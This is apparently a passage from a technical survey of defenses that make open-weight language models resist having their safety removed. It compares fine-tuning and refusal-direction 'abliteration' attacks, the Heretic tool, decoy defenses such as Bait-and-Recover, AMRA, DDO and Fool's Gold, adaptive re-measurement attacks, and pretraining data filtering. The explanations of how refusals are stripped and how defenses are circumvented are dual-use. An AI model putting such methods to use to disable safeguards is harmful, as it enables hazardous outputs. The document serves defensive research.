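Wang and colleagues, who designed SEAM, had already found the same weakness. In an appendix, they report that weight editing succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Training SEAM on more varied refusals lowered the attack's success rate to 36%.

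### Whether this is masking

With image classifiers, one of the classic signs of gradient masking was that attacks without gradients succeeded where gradient attacks failed. Both kinds of attack search the same set of permitted images, and the attacker with gradients has more information, so that attacker should do at least as well.

Part of this argument also applies to weight editing. Full fine-tuning could in principle reach any model that the edit produces, as with LoRA attacks on TAR, so if the edit makes a model harmful and fine-tuning does not, the fine-tuning search has failed. The argument does not apply to supplying the opening words of an answer, because that attack changes the input, not the weights.

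Kuo and colleagues also ran a fine-tuning attack, which makes a direct comparison possible. These are the percentages of BeaverTails requests, a standard set of harmful questions, that got a harmful answer from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Defense | After fine-tuning | After weight editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79.0 |
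| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |

Editing succeeded more often than fine-tuning against every defense in the table, but it also did so on the undefended model, where no defense could mask gradients. The fine-tuning attack was probably just weaker, since nine-tenths of its training data was harmless and it did not have the advantage of many tries per request. The gap between the two attacks is therefore not in itself evidence of masking. A better comparison is how much each defense lowers each attack's success rate. TAR lowered fine-tuning success by 26 points and editing success by 16, which suggests some extra protection against the kind of attack it was trained on. SEAM hardly lowered either.

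The result for SEAM is hard to reconcile with its designers' tests. Wang and colleagues also mixed harmful and harmless data, and harmfulness stayed below 10% even when a fifth of the data was harmful. Kuo and colleagues made only a tenth of the data harmful and measured 73.4%. They trained for twenty passes instead of one, which fits the pattern of defenses weakening under longer training, but they also used a newer Llama model and a different judge. Nobody has yet determined which of these differences explains the higher score.

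Attacks without gradients may also succeed simply because the harmful knowledge is still in the model behind a refusal. TAR and SEAM make it harder to remove the refusals by training, but nothing in their losses prevents someone from removing them by editing the model. If this explanation is right, the gradient may be perfectly accurate. The success of editing therefore doesn't show whether any resistance to fine-tuning comes from a spoiled gradient.

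### Training against the edit

Kuo and colleagues propose closing the second route with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the edit during training. At regular intervals, ART computes a refusal direction for each layer and finds the layer where removing it does most to make harmful answers likely. If $\tilde\theta$ is the weights after that edit, ART then lowers

$$L_{\text{ar}} = -\log\left(L_h(\tilde\theta) + \varepsilon\right)$$

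where $L_h$ is again the loss on harmful answers and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Lowering $L_{\text{ar}}$ raises the harmful loss of the edited model, so harmful answers become less likely even after the refusal direction is gone. A second term keeps the unedited model good at producing harmless answers. Like TAR, ART computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

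ART reduced the success rate of editing on a Gemma model with one billion parameters from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced the rate from 76% to 55%. When the attacker also supplied the opening words, the model with ART alone still answered 67% of requests. ART alone also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%, although refusals fell when ART was added to TAR.

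On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART lowered the success rate of editing attacks from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best overall result, with attack success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for editing. These figures may overstate ART's protection, because it was tested against the same kind of attack it was trained on. Vaccine, TAR and the others also looked best against the attacks their designers had anticipated.

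Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and think that truly robust protection will require eliminating the harmful knowledge. In the earlier version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues similarly conjectured that some attacker will be able to unlock a capability as long as it is still in the released model. They added that removing a capability also has drawbacks.

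## Decoy signals against the removal of refusal by weight editing

Training against simulated weight edits, as ART does, only partly stops attackers from removing a model's refusals. Several defenses from 2026 disguise the refusal signal that attackers must measure before making the edit, or plant a stronger false one beside it, so that the attacker removes the wrong signal. Another defense from the same year lets the attacker remove refusal but makes the model's answers unreliable afterward.

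### Measuring refusal in order to remove it

Abliteration relies on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. An attacker can estimate it by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h(x)]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector of activations at some layer on a prompt $x$. The edit then stops the model from writing along $r$. Suppose a layer has two activations and the averages differ by (1, 0). Removing that direction sets the first activation to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so the model stops refusing but otherwise works much as before.

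*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) cites evidence that refusal in newer models involves several directions, and notes that removing only one can stop a model from refusing without making it give useful answers.

Automated tools deal with this by trying many edits. The best known, an open-source program called Heretic, looks for the edit that leaves the fewest refusals while barely changing the model's output on harmless prompts, as measured by KL divergence. A search takes minutes on one GPU. According to *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), Heretic's documentation reported more than 3,000 user-modified models by May 2026.

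### Bait-and-Recover

Such tools rely on the model using the same signal that they read in its activations. Bait-and-Recover, published in September 2026, makes the two signals differ by adding a small trained correction, the bait, to one layer, which distorts the activations an attacker would read there. A second correction in the next layer, the recovery, repairs the distortion before it can affect the model's answer. The designers merge both corrections into the ordinary weights, so an attacker cannot simply leave them out.

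In the two-activation example, suppose the bait changes the measured difference from (1, 0) to (1, 3). The attacker removes the direction (1, 3) throughout the model. But later layers use (1, 0) again, and removing (1, 3) from that signal leaves (0.9, −0.3), which retains nine-tenths of the refusal signal.

Training minimizes three terms:

$$L = 2\,L_{\text{fisher}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rec}} + 4\,L_{\text{vis}}$$

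The first is the average, over the baited layers, of the Fisher ratio:

$$F = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|^2}{\text{total variance of the two groups}}$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average activations. If the averages are 2 apart and the total variance is 4, the ratio is 1. Doubling the variance halves the ratio, even if the averages stay put. A low ratio means that harmful and harmless prompts look alike at that layer.

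$L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how far the activations after the recovery layer are from their values without the bait. $L_{\text{vis}}$ penalizes a bait that changes the activations by less than 20% of their size. Removing the bait would be the easiest way to minimize $L_{\text{rec}}$, so $L_{\text{rec}}$ trains only the recovery, and the other two terms train only the bait.

The designers placed 15 to 21 of these pairs in the middle and later layers of four models and ran Heretic on each model with and without them. The table shows the lowest percentage of harmful requests refused by any edited model within each KL limit, first without the defense and then with it:

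| Model | KL up to 0.05 | KL up to 0.10 | KL up to 0.20 | KL up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 97 → 78 | 46 → 78 | 24 → 65 | 5 → 60 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 36 → 67 | 11 → 60 | 11 → 50 | 8 → 33 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 17 → 84 | 5 → 67 | 3 → 64 | 2 → 64 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 12 → 82 | 3 → 82 | 2 → 82 | 0 → 59 |
| Average | 40.5 → 77.75 | 16.25 → 71.75 | 10 → 65.25 | 3.75 → 54 |

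The designers treat 0.10 as the main limit, since the defense itself changes the models' ordinary output by less than that. On average, the defense lowered scores by 0.1 points on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, and by about half a point on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The largest loss was 3.9 points on IFEval, for the smallest Gemma model.

In one cell of the table, the defense did worse than no defense. With the tightest limit shown, the undefended 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still refused 97% of requests, while the defended one refused 78%.

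Defended models also did worse than undefended ones in some of the separate results for Heretic's two kinds of search, one of which uses a single direction for the whole model and the other a different direction for each layer. At the main limit, the layer-by-layer search cut refusals to 94% and 99% on the two undefended Qwen models, but to 81% and 88% on the defended ones. On the larger Qwen model, the defended version did worse against this search at every limit with figures for both versions, by as much as 25 points. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that repeated Heretic searches varied by about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

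An attacker facing an undefended Qwen model would use the single-direction search, which works much better there than the layer-by-layer search, so the defense still helped overall at the main limit. But the defense seems to have made the layer-by-layer search more effective on these models. On the smaller one, that search became the attacker's best option once the limit rose to 0.15.

### What an adaptive test would have to show

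*Bait-and-Recover* reports results only for Heretic's default way of estimating the refusal direction. The paper describes robustness to other estimators as an open question and claims no protection against fine-tuning or edits that change the model a lot. It also doesn't compare its method with earlier weight-level defenses.

The released model still refuses harmful requests, so the information it uses to recognize them must be somewhere in the network. An adaptive test would have to show that an attacker who knows about the bait can't find that information by other means. The designers' figures give some reason to think the attacker could. On the smaller Qwen model, each round of training reduced the Fisher ratio at the baited layers to 54% to 75% of its earlier value, so the bait weakened the difference between harmful and harmless prompts but didn't remove it.

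The results for the largest Gemma model also show one of the warning signs from 2018, that loosening the limit on an attack doesn't make it more successful. As the KL limit rose from 0.01 to 0.50, refusals fell from 72% to 1% on the undefended model but stayed at 82% on the defended one, falling to 59% only at a limit of 1.0. Someone who can change the weights freely can make any model stop refusing, so a search that gains nothing from a limit fifty times higher is probably looking in the wrong place. The decoy is meant to misdirect the search this way, so the 82% reflects the search's failure more than how firmly the model refuses.

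A good test would therefore report each model's lowest refusal rate across several kinds of measurement. It would also check whether the edited models give harmful answers, since a model can fail to refuse and still say nothing useful.

### Refusal aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal instead of adding a false one. The method, AMRA, changes the matrices that write to the model's running activations:

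$$\tilde{W} = W + (A - R)^\top R\,W$$

The rows of $R$ are the main directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and the rows of $A$ are random vectors called aliases. Where the original matrix would write along $R$, the new one writes the alias instead. AMRA then adjusts the matrices that read the activations so they respond to the alias much as they did to the original signal.

Truong used a refusal score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. After an attack, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 5.7 without AMRA and 7.8 with it, compared with 10.0 before any attack. The model kept more than half its score without AMRA, so the attack was apparently weak on Llama even without the defense. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, AMRA raised the score after the attack from −16.0 to −1.3, but the unattacked model scored 7.1, and Truong accepts that the attack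 still partly succeeds.

AMRA cost the Llama model little, lowering its GSM8K math score from 70.2% to 68.8%. The Gemma model's score fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

Truong remeasured the refusal direction after applying the defense, so the attacker wasn't working from an outdated estimate. But the tests included only this kind of attack, and Truong names repeated searches and nonlinear methods as possible ways around the aliases.

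A disguise that alters the refusal signal in a fixed way is likely to be vulnerable. Suppose a decoy is always three times as strong as the refusal signal. A prompt that adds 1 to the refusal activation then adds 3 to the decoy, and one that adds 2 adds 6. These changes all lie along the direction (1, 3), so an attacker who measures and removes that direction also removes the refusal signal. Bait-and-Recover avoids this problem only because its decoy disappears at the next layer. Muhamed and colleagues tried three defenses that rotate, shear or reroute the signal in a fixed way, and attacks that measured the direction again succeeded 68% to 92% of the time. AMRA is also a fixed linear rewrite, but it wasn't one of the three.

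### Decoy Direction Optimization

Muhamed and colleagues therefore use a decoy that is not proportional to the refusal signal. Their method, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), takes over a few little-used units in the network. Each one reads the strength $a$ of the refusal signal and writes a shift in an unrelated direction, with a size proportional to

$$g(a) = \beta a^2\, \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta a)$$

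With $\beta = 1$, a harmful prompt with $a = 3$ produces a shift of 8.6, while a harmless one with $a = -3$ produces 0.4. Because the shift grows roughly with the square of $a$, harmful prompts no longer lie along one line. DDO trains the direction of each shift against a simulated attack and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU.

The paper proves a limit on how much the attacker's measured direction can overlap with the true refusal directions. If the decoy has strength $\sigma$ in the measurement, everything else has strength at most $\rho$, and the refusal part of that has strength $\rho_R$, then

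$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma - \rho}$$

With $\sigma = 12$, $\rho = 2$ and $\rho_R = 1$, the overlap is at most 0.1, where 1 would mean the attacker had found a refusal direction exactly. But the bound applies to only one measurement. An attacker who removes the decoy and measures again gets new activations, and Muhamed and colleagues say their bound doesn't guarantee anything about this repeated attack.

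DDO cut the single-measurement attack's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 85.1% to 1.8%, and Heretic's from 88.7% to 18%. It kept the single-measurement attack's success rate below 10% on all six model families in the main tests. On Llama, the MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 66.8% and the MT-Bench conversation score from 7.89 to 7.38.

Muhamed and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the decoy and measures the direction again after each edit, for up to eight rounds. For this they used a version of DDO with more varied decoys. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the Llama model answered and its MT-Bench score:

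| Round | Undefended: answered | Undefended: MT-Bench | DDO: answered | DDO: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2 | 7.89 | 6 | 7.67 |
| 1 | 73 | 7.47 | 0 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 47 | 6.79 | 28 | 7.09 |
| 5 | 63 | 6.21 | 65 | 6.17 |
| 8 | 59 | 6.02 | 53 | 5.82 |

The attacker can stop at the most successful round, so the relevant comparison is 73% for the undefended model against 65% with decoys. Most of the protection was gone by the fifth round. Circuit breakers did worse, reaching 75% by the third round, while RepBend, the best of the trained defenses, reached 58%. The undefended model starts from 73% here rather than 85%, probably because a single automated judge graded these answers, while the earlier figures average three judges.

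The evidence on attackers who remove many directions at once is mixed. Attackers who removed sixteen directions succeeded 39% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and 5% in another, apparently against slightly different versions of the defense. Attempts to find the altered units and switch them off restored only part of the success rate that attackers had lost to the defense.

### Fool's Gold

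Russinovich, at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal. Fool's Gold trains a model so that, once this has happened, it answers requests about chemical and biological hazards fluently but gets something essential wrong. Let $\mathcal{A}(\theta)$ be the weights after a simulated edit. The first stage of training minimizes

$$L_{\text{decoy}}(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) + L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + 2\,L_{\text{KL}}(\theta)$$

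The first term rewards false answers from the edited model. The other two apply to the unedited model and keep it refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before. A second stage samples answers from the edited model and trains it to prefer the flawed ones to the usable ones.

A harmless experiment shows that a model can learn during training to behave differently after a later weight edit. Russinovich trained a model to say a fixed marker phrase. When the training used simulated edits, the model said the phrase in 0.55% of its responses before a real edit and 99.98% after. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

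Russinovich tested the full method on eight models. In seven of them, an automated judge found that 51% to 90% of answers after the edit had a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defense. The eighth, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, had such flaws in only 20% of its answers. An independent expert confirmed 86% of the judge's findings of a fatal flaw, but was also stricter about answers the judge had passed. Adjusting for this cuts the estimated benefit roughly in half.

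Russinovich also tested informed attackers more thoroughly than the designers of the other three defenses did. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, five variants of the edit, each measured afresh, still left fatal flaws in more than 90% of answers. Further training that rewarded the edited model for complying left fatal flaws in over half. That attack scored well by its own measure because the false answers were detailed and on topic.

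Combining 64 answers to the same question was more effective on some models. It produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 25% on a Gemma model and 62.5% on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model (24 requests per model). Training on another model's unchecked answers also undid much of the defense. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of essential details it got right rose from 16% to 38%, compared with 53% for an edited model without the defense. Training on harmless data also lowered the share of fatally flawed answers, but it only made the answers vaguer, and the share of correct details stayed at 16%.

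The defense may harm people who never attacked the model, since someone who downloads an edited copy for an innocent purpose could receive confident falsehoods without warning. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might make a procedure more dangerous, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. The smaller gpt-oss model also became about five percentage points more likely to give a specific wrong value in harmless laboratory protocols, even before any edit. Russinovich did not release the defended models and says that safe deployment would need stronger checks on the false answers.

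### Deliberate masking and the attacker's costs

Bait-and-Recover, AMRA and DDO are masking defenses by design. They leave the harmful knowledge in place behind a refusal and corrupt the measurement that attackers use to remove the refusal. They resemble the defenses of 2018 that shattered gradients, except that they corrupt a difference of averages instead of a gradient. Their designers mostly acknowledge this. *Bait-and-Recover* describes "poisoning" the attacker's signal while leaving the underlying representations intact, and Truong says that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to find without strengthening it.

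Fool's Gold fits the definition less well, since the attacker's measurement is accurate and the edit removes refusal as intended. The model also keeps the correct knowledge, and its WMDP scores don't fall. But the defense means that an edited model's compliance is no longer a sign of a useful answer, so the attacker can't use it to judge success.

Calling a defense masking doesn't settle whether it is worth having. Muhamed and colleagues present DDO as a "cost-raising hardening layer" for a world in which most people who remove refusals run a public tool with its default settings. They propose counting only those attacks that leave the model good enough to be useful:

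$$\max_{a\,:\,U(\theta, a) \ge \tau} A(\theta, a)$$

Here $A$ is the success rate of attack $a$ on the defended weights $\theta$, $U$ is the model's quality after the attack, and $\tau$ is the lowest quality the attacker will accept. In the eight-round test, an attacker who insists on an MT-Bench score of at least 7 gets answers to 73% of requests from the undefended model and 28% from the defended one. If the attacker will accept a score of 6, the defended figure rises to 65%. So DDO offers real protection only when the attacker won't accept a somewhat worse model. A better attack could raise both defended figures.

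The attack takes little extra time. Each round takes about two minutes, so reaching 65% takes about ten. As with DLR-Lock, only one person has to do the work. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 models with altered safety behavior in public repositories, and they note that users can download one instead of running a tool themselves. Someone could also add a successful measurement to the public tool, so that it would work for everyone with its default settings.

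Fool's Gold hinders attackers for longer, because anyone who uses the edited model has to check every answer, and shared copies are just as unreliable. Attackers could also share a repaired copy, but the repair that worked best in Russinovich's tests depended on hazardous information from another source.

All of these defenses are useless if the attacker can get the original weights, because those are easier to edit. Truong, Russinovich, and Muhamed and colleagues each assume that the developer has released only the defended version, and Bait-and-Recover needs the same assumption. The defenses therefore can't protect models that are already public. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO to the models they distribute, but this would do little for a model whose unprotected weights are available elsewhere.

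## Leaving dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Most of the safeguards described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to stop people from reaching it. A developer can instead remove documents containing that knowledge from the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. If that works, there is no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, and the protection depends on how hard it is to teach the model what was left out.

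### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats in the training data and some without it. Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. The second stage uses a small classifier to determine which of the remaining documents to drop.

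The strong filter skips the classifier and drops everything the word list catches, about 8% of pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of training and uses the classifier only on the data for the last 50 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. In a separate run, they dropped only documents that the classifier scored above one half, which removed less than 1%. Even when the word list and the classifier both ran throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

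Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a model can beat chance without knowing the biology. To measure the missing knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

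| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test and may be due to chance. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They still scored well above guessing on multiple choice, either because some knowledge got through the filter or because the questions still had patterns the models could exploit.

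### Teaching the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, over roughly 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. RepNoise and TAR had failed similar tests, so this result is the best evidence that filtering leaves knowledge out instead of hiding it.

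Adding the missing knowledge can still be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps "is not a very large amount". In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already has suitable data could undo the filter for under $100.

The main obstacle for an attacker may be the data. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to build, though that figure includes expert-written questions and so overstates the cost of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless stand-in, but they add that nobody knows how much effort an attacker would need to build an effective dataset.

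Maiwald and colleagues measured the cost of relearning in models that process protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and compared each one with an unfiltered model of the same size. Filtering hurt the larger models more, so they had more to relearn and undoing it cost more. But fine-tuning the largest model until it predicted viral sequences as well as its unfiltered counterpart cost less than $80 and took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in pretraining.

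The filter had still worked as intended. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some virus families, the models lost ability mostly on those families, so the models had not simply inferred the missing material from the rest. Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data. They suggest also controlling access to the data or to the models. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the trend with size is less certain.

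### Supplying the answer in the prompt

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if that fact was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, so someone who connects such a model to a search tool can get around much of the filtering. They reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is a fair point about single facts, but a model might still help someone combine or apply what they find.

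Circuit breakers can partly close this gap. Filtered models with circuit breakers did poorly even with the abstract in the prompt, but none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned them first and then supplied the abstract.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no special facts. Casper and colleagues similarly write that filtering has worked for whole scientific fields but not for narrower topics. They also cite a finding that one version of filtering was ineffective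 for gpt-oss. Offensive hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it overlaps heavily with defensive security.

### 126 steps against 10

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati's group independently tested the strongly filtered model alongside SpecDef. At the highest learning rate, the filtered model took 126 training steps on average to reach 60% on WMDP biology questions, while the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 10. At the next lower rate, Llama took 20 steps, and the filtered model had reached only 47.6% when the test ended at 510 steps.

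The filtered model relearned about twelve times more slowly than Llama, but filtering may not explain the whole gap, because the two models differ in much more than their training data. Llama started at 48.2% and the filtered model at 40.8%, so Llama had less far to go. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at a modest level of ability and describe their models as less capable than others of similar size. Their design may also learn more slowly in general. Rosati's group notes that even the unfiltered version barely learns at learning rates below the second-highest one tested. The table omits that unfiltered version, which would be the right comparison.

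Different training data may help explain the gap between 126 steps and 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, while Rosati's group trained on questions in the same format as the test, so some of the rise to 60% may reflect skill at the test rather than knowledge of biology. Scores can easily rise without added knowledge, as a failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows. They tried to make filtered models harder to retrain by training them on deliberately false biology texts, but the models' scores often went up.

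### What removing information can guarantee

Rosati and colleagues later ran the missing comparison as part of a more general argument about filtering and unlearning. They ask whether a developer who has removed all the harmful information can guarantee that relearning it will take many steps. They measure information by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are statistically independent.

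Suppose the harmful documents are drawn independently of the safe ones, the filter catches every harmful document, and nothing else in training depends on them. The finished weights then have zero mutual information with the harmful documents. A guarantee based on this would be some number of steps $B$ that depends only on the amount of information left. But an attacker can apply an output-preserving rewrite, which leaves this information unchanged too. If $T_g(\theta)$ is such a rewrite and $\tau$ is again the number of steps that attack $A$ needs, the guarantee has to satisfy

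$$B \le \inf_g\ \tau(T_g(\theta); A)$$

It can guarantee no more than the fastest rewrite allows. A useful guarantee would still be possible if every rewrite were slow, but Rosati and colleagues use an example to rule it out.

Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the harmful answer be $X$ itself. The model outputs $aX$. Training on safe data leaves $a$ at 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the harmful answer. The attacker's loss is $(a-1)^2/2$, which has slope $-1$ at $a = 0$. One gradient step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model then always gives the harmful answer. Even with no harmful information in the weights, no guarantee that covers this model and this attack can put the number of steps the attacker needs above one.

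A small change to the example brings back masking. Let the output be $abX$, with the weights $(a, b)$ starting at either $(0, 1)$ or $(0, 0)$. Both models always output 0. Gradient descent from $(0, 1)$ reaches $(1, 1)$ and a perfect score in one step. It never moves from $(0, 0)$ because both slopes are zero, so a tester might call that model unbreakable. But an attacker can change $b$ to 1 without affecting the output, and then needs only one step. A model can therefore lack the harmful information and also have a gradient that makes it look more resistant than it is.

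The theorem doesn't prove that real filtered models are easy to retrain. Its one-number model learns instantly because its input already contains the answer and it lacks only a weight to pass it on. A language model trained on plenty of ordinary biology may be in a similar position, already having most of the concepts it needs to learn the rest. Rosati and colleagues saw some of this in BERT-Tiny, a small pretrained language model that learned to tell world news from business news in about 75 updates, with no earlier training on the task. A model of the same design with random weights failed to learn it in 1,000.

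The rewritten model described in the first section was the strongly filtered one from *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues also counted how many updates it and the unfiltered model needed to answer 60% of the attack's own training questions correctly. Before any rewrite, the unfiltered model typically took 125 updates and the filtered one 150, a far smaller gap than with Llama. The rewrite reduced the filtered model's count to 125. A different rewrite raised the unfiltered model's count to 225, making it appear more resistant than the filtered one although it had been trained on all the biology.

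This experiment doesn't fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the filtered model's resistance was just an artifact. They sped up the filtered model but never tried the same rewrite on the unfiltered one, which might have become faster still. By their own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. Their attack also lasted only 293 updates and used test questions, so the 10,000-step result with scientific papers hasn't been tested the same way. They say elsewhere in the paper that filtering can still be useful and that their conclusion concerns these particular runs.

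### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

Filtering gives a model no signal about how to behave on the missing subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the removed documents to provide one. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models with up to about one billion parameters on educational web text, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They ranked the documents by medical content with a classifier and left the highest-ranked ones, 20% of all tokens, out of ordinary training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of these documents, making it worse at predicting them. This added about 2% to the computation.

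The attacker fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on other medical papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
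| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

The ratio grew quickly with model size, and the largest model's loss on general text was only slightly higher than with filtering alone. But both defenses failed after very little fine-tuning. Each step used about 41,000 tokens, so filtering alone lasted two or three steps and suppression lasted about 51, or 2.09 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi note that this is 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens.

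A model can also match the target loss on medical papers without regaining medical knowledge. When the 521-million-parameter model with filtering alone reached the target, it was no better at medical questions than before the attack. It had probably learned the papers' style and vocabulary first. At the same point, the suppressed model was still further behind on medical questions, but it had also become worse at general ones, so missing medical knowledge does not explain the whole gap.

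### Missing knowledge or a harder starting point

Both kinds of model had the same documents filtered out, so missing documents alone can't easily explain the factor of 20. Suppression might remove medical knowledge that the model picks up from the remaining text. It might also leave the weights in a state from which medicine is slow to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave the question open and suggest studying the models' internal representations to answer it.

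Their results do rule out the explanation that suppressed models take longer to retrain only because they start with a higher loss. Before the attack, the largest suppressed model's loss on medical papers was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for filtering alone. But the model that went through unlearning after pretraining started 4.05 above and still needed only one and a half times as many tokens as filtering alone. In another experiment, running the optimizer differently tripled the starting gap of a 224-million-parameter model, from 8.11 to 25.23, but the model was easier to retrain because nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps.

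The timing of suppression also matters. At 521 million parameters, applying the same kind of suppression after pretraining increased the number of tokens needed by only 6%. Suppression during pretraining evidently changes how the model learns medicine later, and a high loss on medical text isn't enough to detect that change.

The BERT-Tiny experiments are a reason to be cautious about what that change is. Rosati and colleagues trained some copies on the news task and then used unlearning to remove it. These copies took about 250 updates to relearn the task, more than three times as long as copies never trained on it. The extra delay can't be due to missing knowledge, since the slower copies had seen more of the task. For one of them, rewriting the model without changing its outputs cut relearning from 280 updates to 25.

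Glarou and Jaggi didn't try this kind of rewrite on their suppressed models, but they did tune the attacker's learning rate for each model, which guards against the simplest version of the problem. If a rewrite removed most of the factor of 20, the extra resistance would be masking on top of a real gap in knowledge. If the factor remained, suppression would have made medicine harder to learn in a way that attackers could not easily reverse.

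## Tests that separate robustness from masking

Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining made it twenty times as hard to relearn, but they tested only one kind of attack. Every result for a weight-level defense is similarly limited to the attacks tested, because researchers have never agreed on which weight changes an attacker may make.

### What a developer can claim

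Image researchers had a natural limit on which attacks to study. Only changes too small to alter what the picture shows are of interest, because a classifier that answers "dog" after an attacker swaps a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog has made no mistake. A classifier that resists small changes may still be insecure in other ways, but everyone can measure the same thing.

A language model, by contrast, should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this removes any meaningful limit on the input, and that an attacker with an open-weight model is stronger still, because they can change the weights too. Nobody studied fine-tuning as an attack on image classifiers, since anyone can make a classifier inaccurate by training it badly. Someone who fine-tunes a language model wants a particular harmful ability and may not mind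 if the model's other abilities get worse.

A limit on how far the weights may move would not help. The attacker has no reason to respect it, and can change the weights drastically without changing any output. With enough data and computing power, the attacker can also retrain the model completely. A developer can therefore truthfully claim only that making the model harmful takes a certain amount of data and computing power, not that the model is safe against fine-tuning.

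The compute an attack needs should be compared with the compute the same attack needs on the undefended model, which shows how much the defense adds. It should also be compared with the compute needed to get an equally harmful model another way, by training a new one or starting from a different open-weight model. Suppose an attack takes 1 GPU-hour on the undefended model and 1,000 on the defended one. If a rival model with no defense is nearly as good and takes 2 GPU-hours to attack, the defense has only doubled the compute the attacker needs.

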